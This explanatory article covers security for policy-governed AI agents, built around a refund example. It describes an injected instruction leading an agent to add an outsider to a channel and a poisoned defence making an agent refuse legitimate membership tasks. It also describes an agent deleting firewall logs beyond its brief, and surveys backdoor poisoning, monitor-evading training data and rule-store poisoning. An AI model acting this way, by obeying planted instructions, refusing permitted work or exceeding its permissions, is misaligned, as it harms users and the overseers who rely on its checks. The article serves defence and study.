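# Data poisoning, replay attacks and correlated failure in policy-governed AI systems

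## What is a policy-governed AI system, and what does it have to trust?

A policy-governed AI system is one whose actions must pass a policy before they take effect. The policy is the set of rules for which actions the system may take. A separate mechanism checks each proposed action against these rules, then allows it, refuses it or escalates it to a person. The need for this mechanism grew with AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by calling software tools such as email, databases or payment services. An agent can move money, and it is easy to mislead. Anyone who can put text in front of it can attempt a prompt injection, hiding instructions in a document or message in the hope that the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes the underlying fault as merging the choice of an action with the decision about whether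 anyone has authorised it, which security engineers normally keep separate. According to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026), the industry has responded by taking the authorisation decision away from the model and making it at the point where the action would execute.

A policy-governed AI system can go wrong even when every component works as designed. Poisoning corrupts the data or rules, so the system correctly applies the wrong rule. In a replay attack, someone reuses a genuine message at a time or in a context its sender did not intend, and the system correctly verifies it. In a common-cause failure, several checks, each with a decent record, miss the same case because of a shared cause.

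### One refund, from request to payment

Suppose a company's AI agent can issue refunds of up to $200 without a manager's approval. Every proposed refund goes through a rule layer, made up of coded checks with no language model, and then a judge model, a second language model that reads the proposal and returns a verdict. Refunds above $200 then go to a manager for approval.

A customer writes that a $340 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order and proposes a call to the payment tool to refund $340 to the card used for the purchase. The company's payment gateway intercepts the call and holds it before any money moves. The gateway is the enforcement point, the component that carries out or blocks the action. The US standards agency NIST defines the decision point as the component that "computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies".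 Here it is a service that loads the current rules from the policy store (the database where the company keeps them), runs the rule layer and calls the judge model. The rule layer confirms that the order exists, that the refund does not exceed the price paid and that nobody has already refunded the order. It also finds that $340 is over the limit. The judge model compares the customer's story with the proposed refund and finds that they fit. Because the refund is over the limit, the decision point sends the manager a request. Once the manager approves it, the gateway releases the payment and writes a log entry.

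That one refund involved at least eight messages: customer to agent, agent to gateway, gateway to decision point, policy store to decision point, decision point to manager, manager back to decision point, decision point to gateway with the verdict, and gateway to payment provider. An attacker can tamper with any of these channels. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, warns that attackers may alter, replay or spoof messages between the components of an agent system. It also says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. The $200 threshold therefore belongs in the policy store and should not depend on the agent's judgement.

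Commercial products work much like this. In AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a gateway intercepts each request from an agent, and a policy engine checks it against stored rules before it reaches the tool. AWS's example rule lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds only below $500. The engine denies any request that no rule permits, and a single matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules. Joshi and colleagues' prototype likewise denies a request after any internal failure, whether a timeout, an exception or a missing rule. It returns a decision in under 10 milliseconds, so the check takes almost no time compared with a manager's review.

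### The forms a policy takes

The $200 limit is written in code, the most exact form a policy can take. Code gives the same answer every time, and engineers can analyse it before they deploy it. But people have to write the code, and they can easily make small mistakes. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the manual for the language of the refund rule above, states the requirement as refunds of "$500 or less" but implements it with a test for amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. This mistake is harmless, and the page correctly explains what the code does, but similar mismatches can arise whenever people turn intentions into rules.

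Language models now do some of this translating. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) translated into Datalog, a logic language, the written rules of a customer-service benchmark, including those on cancellations, refunds and payments. Enforcing the translated rules raised the agents' average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail tasks, although one of the three models did slightly worse in both. The translation is not guaranteed to be correct. Because the translating model may drop a clause, invent a rule or misstate a condition, Palumbo and colleagues check that each requirement has a rule and each rule has a source.

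Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, have a model write a new policy for each task. In their example, also a refund, a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. A list of permitted tools alone would let the agent send any amount to anyone, but their policy ties the recipient and the amount to what the transaction history returned.

The judge model works from plain-language text, which can cover cases no programmer foresaw, but whether the text has any effect depends on how the model reads it. Palumbo and colleagues gave an agent a written instruction not to leak secrets, then had it summarise a document containing an injected request for them. The agent leaked the secrets in all five trials. With coded rules outside the model, it leaked them in none, under each of three configurations. Five trials is a small sample, but the difference is large. The surrounding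 software also assembles and trims what the model sees, so it can lose part or all of the policy before the model decides. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) recommends stopping when the active policy does not fit, because the model would otherwise be called with only part of its rules.

The system looks up some rules in a database when it makes a decision. Refund terms differ by country and product, so the judge model may look up the relevant paragraphs, and whatever the search returns becomes the policy for that refund. Other rules develop from experience. Suppose the agent keeps notes on past cases, including a note that customers who send a photo are usually honest. After some months, such notes influence refunds as strongly as anything in the policy store, though nobody wrote them as policy. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a review of 66 studies, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues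 (2026) point out that retrieved documents and memories can both contain an attacker's instructions, and that a poisoned memory can alter later plans.

*AGENTCAP* uses a narrow and more controlled form of learning from experience. Its rules stay fixed, but each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value with every anomalous outcome. Three anomalies in a row bring the score to 0.274, below the 0.3 threshold at which the system withdraws all the agent's permissions. The score depends partly on labels that the host software assigns to outcomes, so whoever controls the labels can change the score.

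The last form is behaviour trained into a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The judge model learned to recognise fraudulent requests this way, and nobody can print out what it learned as a list of rules. Harmful changes to the weights are also hard to remove. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists poisoned training data and manipulated models among the ways attackers keep their access through restarts and changed credentials.

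The refund system uses all of these forms at once, and different people look after each of them.

### Integrity, freshness, independence and authenticity

For the refund system, integrity means that the policy and the data are the ones their owners intended. Even a perfect rule about the price paid is useless if someone has edited the price. Palumbo and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee holds only if the facts they feed to the policy describe events faithfully. Integrity is also hard to establish. Joshi and colleagues store with every decision a hash of the loaded rules, a short fingerprint that changes if the rules change. An investigator can use it to establish which version was in force in March, but not whether the company intended that version to be in force.

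A message is fresh if it was made for the present exchange. The manager approved $340 for one broken coffee machine, so the system should reject the same approval if it arrives again next month. The six agencies recommend that every message carry integrity and freshness checks. They also describe a scenario in which a customer-support agent relies on cached authorisation decisions. An attacker who has compromised a third-party scheduling component uses those decisions to reach account-management functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Even a fresh approval can become invalid between the check and the payment, if a user revokes it or another process changes what it referred to. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes checking again at the instant the action takes effect.

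Checks are independent if a miss by one does not make a miss by another more likely. If the rule layer and the judge model each miss one harmful refund in ten and are independent, both miss one in a hundred; if they always miss the same ones, the second check adds nothing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several overlapping layers and multiple independent monitoring systems. It is harder to tell whether layers are independent than to count them. If someone changes the price on an order from $34 to $340, a $340 refund would pass the rule layer because it does not exceed the recorded price, and pass the judge model because it is consistent with the order. The manager would see the same wrong figure on the screen.

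A fourth property is authenticity, which means that the message really comes from its stated sender. Digital signatures establish this and also reveal later changes to the signed text, which is probably why people tend to think they guarantee more than they do. Last month's approval is authentic and unaltered but stale. A new refund limit signed with the administrator's key is authentic and current but may still be wrong, because a thief has the key or the administrator is dishonest. Conversely, a manager's refund approval in an unsigned chat message may be real and current, but the gateway cannot verify it.

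*AGENTCAP* illustrates this division. It issues a signed token for each approved action, which names the agent, the action, the session, an expiry time and the number of calls it covers. In the paper's banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. Anyone with the right key can confirm the signature without contacting the issuer. The gateway must still check whether the token has expired or been revoked and how many calls remain, because the answers can change after the token is signed.

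### Who can change what

Attackers differ mainly in where they stand. The table sorts them by position in the refund system.

| Position | What the attacker can change | In the refund system | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor of training data | What a model has learned, including a backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger | The judge model passes any request that contains the trigger | Integrity of the learned policy |
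| Writer to the policy store | The rules, and so every later decision | The automatic limit rises from $200 to $2,000 | Integrity of the written policy |
| Author of content the agent reads | The agent's proposals, and the verdict of any model that reads the same content | A note in an attachment leads the agent to propose someone else's card | Integrity of data; independence, if several checks read the note |
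| Holder of old messages | When and where a genuine message arrives, and nothing inside it | A used approval for $340 arrives a second time | Freshness |
| Authorised insider | Whatever the role allows, with valid credentials | A manager approves refunds for a friend | Integrity, with authenticity intact |

The positions overlap: if the agent saves a customer's message to its memory and consults it in later cases, that customer has written part of its learned policy. An insider may also need very little authority. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks a software-patching agent to also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its own permissions allow it.

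Research has covered these positions unevenly. Baek and colleagues closely examined 22 attack studies with public code or data, and most of the evidence concerns prompts, memory and tools, usually with a single agent. Their review has little on training-data poisoning, partly because it excluded work on the subject that involved nothing specific to agents.

### What enforcement designs take for granted

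The new enforcement designs do well against attackers who write hostile content. Suresh and Gao report no successful attacks on GPT-5.4 across two standard benchmarks of prompt injection. On one of them, AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent completed only 62.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 83.7%. Tiffany and colleagues ran a harder test, which assumed that the attacker already controls the agent completely and checked whether the policy still allows any sequence of actions that reaches the attacker's goal. The policies allowed no such sequence for 93% to 95% of the AgentDojo attacks and 62% to 85% of those on a benchmark of longer tasks, depending on which model wrote the policies.

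All of these figures depend on a trustworthy policy. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy faithfully represents what the user wants, and their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. Enforcement cannot supply a condition that the policy's author forgot. Tiffany and colleagues write that "an adversary-controlled policy is equivalent to no policy at all." Suresh and Gao concede that their review tools cannot make up for an over-permissive policy or a source that the policy's author was wrong to trust. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* does not cover dishonest issuers of approvals or any fact the policy omits. *Agentao* (2026), a design for the software that runs an agent, assumes that the host application and the enforcement mechanism can be trusted and does not address attacks during training.

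The assumption is reasonable, since every monitor needs something to measure actions against, and these papers state it openly. Tiffany and colleagues also try to justify it by showing the model that writes the policy only the user's request and the tools' documentation, which keeps hostile content out of the policy. They allow one exception, when a user tells the agent to carry out the tasks listed on a web page and the page is used in writing the policy. They argue that the user has delegated the decision to the page, which seems right, but the page's author is then in the same position as someone who can write to the policy store. Their security test treats this case strictly, counting any part of a policy that comes from tainted content as permitting everything.

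Still, the attack rates measure enforcement when the policy is right, not how often it is right. Strong enforcement may make corrupting the policy more useful to an attacker. If a company means to limit refunds to $200 but the policy sets the limit at $2,000, a judge model might still refuse some of the larger refunds, while a coded rule would allow every refund up to $2,000. Analysis before deployment helps with some errors. AWS's tools check for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy, and Palumbo and colleagues can search for contradictions. But the $2,000 limit contradicts nothing and can be satisfied, so a reviewer would have to know that the company meant $200 to find the error.

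## How does poisoned training data change a model's decisions?

The judge model learns its rules from examples, so someone who can change the examples can change later verdicts without touching the policy store. Those learned rules are not visible in the policy store, as a wrong refund limit would be.

### From a training example to a verdict

Suppose the company made its judge model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples are 20,000 past refund requests, each labelled "pass" or "refuse". For each request, the model computes a probability for each verdict. The training software compares these probabilities with the label and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the labelled verdict more likely. Adjustments in the same direction add up, so after thousands of examples the model leans towards refusal whenever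 a request has features that went with refusals in the training examples.

Poisoned examples go through the same arithmetic, and their effect depends on how much honest data pushes back. If an attacker labels a few ordinary fraudulent requests "pass", hundreds of similar requests with the right label undo most of the damage. A feature that honest requests never contain meets no such resistance. Logistic regression, a much simpler kind of classifier, shows why. It has one weight per feature, and each training example changes that weight by

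learning rate × (label − predicted probability) × feature value

where the label is 1 for "pass" and 0 for "refuse", and the learning rate sets the size of the steps. Let the feature be an odd phrase, with value 1 if the request contains it and 0 if not. Every honest example has a zero there and leaves the weight alone, whether the company has 20,000 honest examples or 20 million. Only the poisoned ones move it. A language model has no separate weight for each phrase, so honest examples do interfere somewhat, but the same logic probably goes a long way towards explaining why a few hundred examples can be enough.

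Data poisoning is older than language models. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed that an attacker could raise the error rate of a support vector machine, an earlier kind of classifier, by adding chosen points to its training data.

### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

*The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) distinguishes nontargeted attacks, which make a model worse in general, from targeted attacks, which make it produce outputs the attacker has chosen. Backdoors, which are targeted attacks with a trigger, deserve separate treatment because they are much harder for testers to find.

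An attacker who only wants to hurt the company could aim for general degradation. With enough wrong labels in its training data, the judge model starts refusing honest customers and passing dishonest ones. The attacker should need to poison a sizeable share of the data, because correctly labeled examples of the same kind offset the poisoned ones. An ordinary accuracy test would also reveal the damage.

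A targeted error affects fewer cases. For example, a dishonest buyer might want the model to approve every refund for one type of coffee machine. If 5 of the company's 10,000 test cases concern that machine and the model gets all 5 wrong, its measured accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points, which nobody would investigate. An auditor who happened to look at coffee machines would still find the pattern.

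A backdoor works for any product and any amount, and the attacker decides when to use it. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in one in a million honest requests, a test set of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of containing it.

### The 250-document result

Until recently, most research on poisoning language models assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They studied mainly pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, much of it from the public web.

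The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so they trained the largest model on 260 billion tokens. They trained some of the smaller models on half or double the standard amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times, which produced 72 models.

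The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is harmless and easy to measure. The team appended the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise above 50 means the text is noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the larger model's 260 billion training tokens. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard 12 billion tokens, a share about 22 times as large, yet the attack worked about equally well on both models.

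If an attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, larger training sets are easier to poison, because the attacker's work stays the same while the data comes from more websites where someone could plant a document. If the attacker instead needed 0.1% of the data, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length, and a model with ten times the data would take ten times as many. One person could write 250 web pages. Getting them into a training set is a separate problem, but Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

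The team's smaller fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to the judge model. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

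The pretraining result is well known but narrow. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model output gibberish is very different from making it steal data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. If the refund system's decision point denies requests after any internal failure, as Joshi and colleagues' prototype does, a judge model that returned gibberish would probably cause a refusal. The attacker could use this to block refunds but not to steal them. Souly and colleagues also left open whether such backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant or agent.

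### Whether later training removes the poison

Their own evidence on this was mixed. They planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, and then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining on web text would persist in a working agent. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. This time the planted behaviour was dangerous, because the trigger was meant to make the agent issue a command of the attacker's choosing. The backdoor survived the clean training. With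 a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent reads, it did so for 10.5%.

These figures count a prompt as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts produced the command. If attempts were independent and all prompts equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. That rate would still be a problem for an operator whose agent handles thousands of requests, but the agent would produce the command in roughly one of every 12 attempts rather than nine of every ten.

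A share of 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens here, nearly 240 times as much poison as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tested a share of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is roughly the amount of text in those documents. The attack's success rate on the largest model was still above zero, so a small attacker may be able to cause a harmful action, though not yet reliably. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the naturally occurring trigger, success rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three models were trained on the same amount of text and poison, so size is the likely cause. It is unknown whether the trend continues up to today's largest models.

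Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, got nearly the opposite result for poison added during fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning set included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of these, or 90 examples, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. After clean preference training, which uses pairs of answers in which a reviewer has marked the better one, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero in all four models tested (1.7 to 8 billion parameters).

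Both teams drew their clean preference pairs from the same public Anthropic dataset. Those pairs teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the behaviour that Sanderson and colleagues' poison had disrupted. They presumably contain little about which commands to run on a computer, so they would have done little to correct the behaviour planted in Hu and colleagues' agents. On this reading, clean training repairs a backdoor when it covers the same behaviour. A company that retrains its judge model on honest refund decisions might get some protection, but it could not rely on that protection without knowing what the attacker had planted.

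### Poisoned data that passes a screen

Developers also screen training data, usually for examples that are harmful in themselves. Two results from late 2026 show how this can fail.

The first builds on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In the original case, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after researchers fine-tuned it on deliberately insecure code. A screen of the training data could catch insecure code. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attacker could get the same effect with data that looks innocent.

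The attacker was a Claude model instructed to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production but make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor as it worked, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The setup favoured the attacker, since an outsider would not normally have access to the developer's monitor, and such a monitor is only one of several defences at Anthropic. Nobody deployed the resulting models. The experiment shows that training data can make a model misaligned even when a monitor classifies the text as harmless.

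*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a batch of training data could be almost harmless alone but create a backdoor when mixed with clean data. A screener who trains a trial model only on a suspicious batch, and accepts the batch if the model behaves normally, could therefore miss the threat.

In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for requests that mentioned a certain name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these poisoned lists, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 similar lists that the same model had written without the German instruction, the trained copy answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned the name and to none that did not. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and even twenty times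 as many of them raised the rate of German answers to at most 4.0%. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and the effect disappeared when all of them were.

Adding clean training data also strengthened the effect of the poison in the other experiments. An image classifier trained on 500 mislabelled digits, each carrying a small mark, misread 9.8% of marked digits of other kinds. With 9,000 clean digits added to the training set, it misread 60.5%. In a test more obviously relevant to safety, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the grading of its tasks under an instruction that openly asked for this. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate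 reached 15.7% under that instruction but stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary one.

Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. In the poisoned lists, the trigger name and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either one. It favours the task, because that takes a smaller change to the weights, and so nothing shows in ordinary conversation. Clean lists contain the task without the name or the German influence. They rule out the task as the cause, which leaves the name. In a regression model with these two features, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

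L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and q the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples it is 76%. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), it stays at 3% however much of it there is.

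The last prediction mostly held. When the team replaced the clean number lists with general instruction data, the German answers disappeared. In the grading experiment, though, one general dataset still raised the misalignment rate to 9.7%. The model also doesn't explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes worked without clean data. The language experiments used only two small open-weight models, with poison the researchers made themselves.

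The effect of clean data on a backdoor thus varied across the studies. It made little difference in Souly and colleagues' mixtures, removed Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor when it came afterwards, and was necessary for most of Clarke and colleagues' effects. In the refund company's ordinary operations, one regional office might supply a biased batch of refund decisions in which every request names the region. A trial model trained on that batch alone might look fine, but the judge model could learn to treat the region's name as a trigger if the batch were mixed with honest decisions from other regions.

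### Poisoning through feedback

The refund system produces new training data every day. Managers overturn some verdicts, customers complain about others, and banks report payments that turned out to be fraudulent. If the company retrains its judge model on these outcomes every month, anyone who can report an outcome can add to the model's training data.

A rival who files false fraud reports against honest customers pushes the model towards over-refusal, where it blocks refunds the company wants to pay. A corrupt reviewer who marks fraudulent refunds as legitimate pushes it towards approving fraud. Wrong approvals can continue even after the attacker has stopped. When the judge model passes a fraudulent refund and nobody notices, the case enters the next training set as an example of a good refund, which trains the model to repeat the mistake. Wrong refusals persist because the company rarely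 finds out whether a customer it turned away was honest.

The closest experiment is in the second half of Sanderson and colleagues' study, although it tested chat models rather than fraud or moderation classifiers. They corrupted reviewer labels by swapping the preferred and rejected answers wherever the trigger appeared. One pipeline used the labels to train a reward model, which scores answers to guide the main model's training. Swapping 5% of the pairs had little effect alone, as did poisoning 2% of the earlier refusal examples, but doing both restored the backdoor. In a pipeline without a reward model, the attack needed 2% of the pairs swapped to succeed completely on the smallest chat model, but 1% was nearly enough if the attacker had also poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 23 examples).

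A team that audits each stage separately would therefore find two problems that each look negligible. This could happen at the refund company, where different people probably manage the original training set and the monthly feedback. If a refund classifier were as easy to poison as these chat models, a single reviewer who handles 50 requests a day could supply the 90 bad labels needed in two days.

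### Deliberate campaigns

In the experiments above, researchers poisoned models they had trained themselves, but people outside laboratories are also trying to poison models. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a new project that aims to sabotage AI models by getting companies' web crawlers to collect corrupted training data. According to a source who spoke to The Register, its members work for major US AI companies. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* adds that the project asks website owners to embed links that lead crawlers to the corrupted data, and that it was inspired by research showing that small amounts of poison can work.

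Poison Fountain's effect on any actual model is unknown. The 250-document result may not apply to it, because that result concerns a backdoor with a trigger. Poison Fountain aims to degrade models generally, so its corrupted text has to compete with a vast amount of accurate text on the same subjects. Developers may also be able to recognise and drop material from a publicly announced source.

AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a better documented success, in which a Reddit group with 46,000 followers once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries draw on pages retrieved at the time of the search, so the false posts could have had this effect even if no model had trained on them. The incident shows that organised groups can produce convincing false material, but not that they have changed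 a model's weights.

### Filtering and provenance

When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a filter mostly makes it harder rather than preventing it. If 250 documents must get through and the filter catches 90%, the attacker has to plant 2,500, which helps the defender, particularly if planting so many attracts attention. This calculation assumes that the filter catches the attacker's documents as often as other bad ones. Balcells Obeso and colleagues' result suggests that it will not if the attacker can practise against it. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison read like ordinary technical prose, which leaves little for a filter to detect. Stricter filtering also removes honest data. A filter that wrongly rejects 1% of the company's 20,000 refund requests removes 200, and these will tend to be the unusual cases that are most useful for training the judge model.

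Given Clarke and colleagues' finding, the company needs to test each batch as part of the mixture in which it will be used, by training the judge model with and without that batch. This is feasible for a small fine-tuned model but not for pretraining. The tester still has to guess the trigger, and can start with whatever sets the batch apart from the rest of the data, such as a region's name or a template that only one office uses. Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but they have not tested this.

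A provenance record shows where each example came from, who labelled it and when. The company can use it to limit how many examples any one person or customer account contributes, which matters if a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough to change a model's decisions, however large the dataset. Training several models on separate parts of the data and having them vote limits a single contributor's influence in a similar way. If a reviewer is found to be corrupt, the company can also use the record to find all of that reviewer's labels and retrain without them. Provenance cannot establish that a label is right, because the record of a corrupt reviewer's label can be complete and accurate even when the label is wrong.

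The company can keep such records for its own refund decisions, but not for the base model, whose training data it has probably never seen. Downloading a model adds another opportunity for tampering. A TechNews report, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), describes a test in which Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Ordinary acceptance tests are unlikely to reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

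## How can the rules themselves be poisoned?

A changed rule takes effect with the next refund, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until the company retrains its judge model. The most direct way to change a rule is to edit the policy store. An attacker can also target whatever else the system treats as a rule: the documents a search returns, the lessons a defence derives from past attacks, an agent's memory, and the instruction files and tool descriptions an agent reads.

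Permissive poisoning makes a system allow actions that its owners want to refuse, as when someone raises the automatic refund limit from $200 to $2,000. Restrictive poisoning makes it refuse actions they want to allow, which is a form of over-refusal. An attacker who can write to the store of AWS's policy engine can loosen the policy by adding a "permit" rule or deleting a "forbid" rule. The attacker can tighten it just as easily by adding a "forbid" rule, which overrides every "permit" rule, so a single false rule against refunding coffee machines would block all such refunds.

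### One false rule among sixty

A company with hundreds of plain-language refund rules will not usually show them all to the judge model for every request. Software picks out the few that seem most relevant. It turns the request and each rule into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then scores every rule by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge, and passes the k highest-scoring rules to the model. Engineers call this top-k retrieval. If k is 3, a false rule reaches the model whenever

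similarity(request, false rule) > third-highest similarity(request, genuine rule)

The comparison takes no account of who wrote a rule or whether it is correct.

*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tested rule poisoning in a simulated military system. A language model assigned drones, ground vehicles and a robot to guard several gates, guided by the three rules most similar to each command from a base of 60. The researchers added one false rule, which directed every vehicle to the north gate, and it was among the three rules given to the model for 17 of 20 commands. For an order to secure all the gates, the false rule ranked first with a similarity of 0.8436, just ahead of the best genuine rule at 0.8315. For a report of an unknown vehicle at the west gate, it ranked third with 0.8310, behind genuine rules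 at 0.8521 and 0.8390. Rules for one narrow job share most of their vocabulary, so their scores are close together and a false rule needs only a small advantage to displace a genuine one.

False rules also push genuine ones out of the search results. When Solanki and colleagues added five false rules, an average of 2.65 of the three search results were false, which left the model with about one genuine rule for every three commands. A coded policy engine evaluates every rule that applies, but a prohibition the search doesn't return has no effect on the model's decision.

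The attack assumes that the attacker can add rules to the base but not edit existing ones, and knows which embedding model the system uses and how its owners categorise the rules. The attacker does not need to know the commands in advance. Solanki and colleagues suggest that a compromised synchronisation process, an untrusted operator or a supply-chain attack could provide write access.

The figure of 17 in 20 also measures exposure to false rules rather than harm, because the team counted a mission as failed if any false rule reached the model's context, whatever the model then ordered. Their judge model identified false rules by comparing the retrieved rules with a clean copy of the base. That is a sensible way to score an experiment, but a company with a trusted clean copy could load its rules from that copy instead.

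Their proposed defence screens the retrieved rules with two detectors. The first learns which region of the embedding space the genuine rules occupy and flags anything outside it. The second uses the base's three categories (workflow, rules of engagement and vehicle capabilities). A genuine workflow rule lies close to other workflow rules and further from the rest, whereas a false rule written to match every kind of command lies about equally far from all three categories. For each rule, the second detector finds the distance to the nearest rule in each category and subtracts the smallest from the largest. Genuine rules scored above 0.20 and false ones below 0.15, so the team set it to flag anything below 0.17. The system fetches ten candidates, drops the flagged ones and gives the model the best three that remain. Together the detectors caught all 24 false rules in the test, flagged no genuine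 ones and added about 7 milliseconds per mission.

This perfect score says little about new rules. The team chose the threshold after seeing the gap, and the genuine rules in the test were the same 60 they had used to fit the detectors. The reported settings of the first detector make the problem worse. It measures the closeness of two rules as

exp(−0.1 × squared distance)

and the embeddings have 768 numbers, each scaled to a variance of 1. The squared distance between two typical rules is then about 2 × 768 = 1,536, which makes their closeness practically zero. Any rule the detector has not seen before, honest or false, would look foreign to it, so it probably works as little more than a list of known rules. Because the system permanently deletes whatever it flags, it could also delete a genuine new prohibition. Solanki and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future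 work.

### A defence that learned too broad a rule

Some defences, such as SED (Self-Evolving Defense), write their own rules. After each task, SED reviews what the agent did. If its judge model finds the episode harmful, another model writes a general rule against repeating it, which SED stores and uses in later tasks. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) shows that an attacker can exploit this process without access to the stored rules.

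The experiment used a simulated Slack workspace from the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent, which ran on the open-weight model Nemotron, read content with a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, and obeyed it. SED's judge correctly classed the episode as harmful, but SED then produced a rule that treated membership changes themselves as unsafe, when the rule should have been to ignore membership changes requested by untrusted content.

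Noor and Jiang then froze SED's memory and gave the agent five legitimate membership and invitation tasks in each of ten runs. With a clean version of SED, which had already learned from one unrelated attack, the agent completed all 50. After the poisoned episode, it completed 18 of 50 and refused at least one legitimate request in every run. It still completed all the unrelated tasks. The original attack also failed in all 60 attempts, so a company that tracked only blocked attacks would see nothing wrong.

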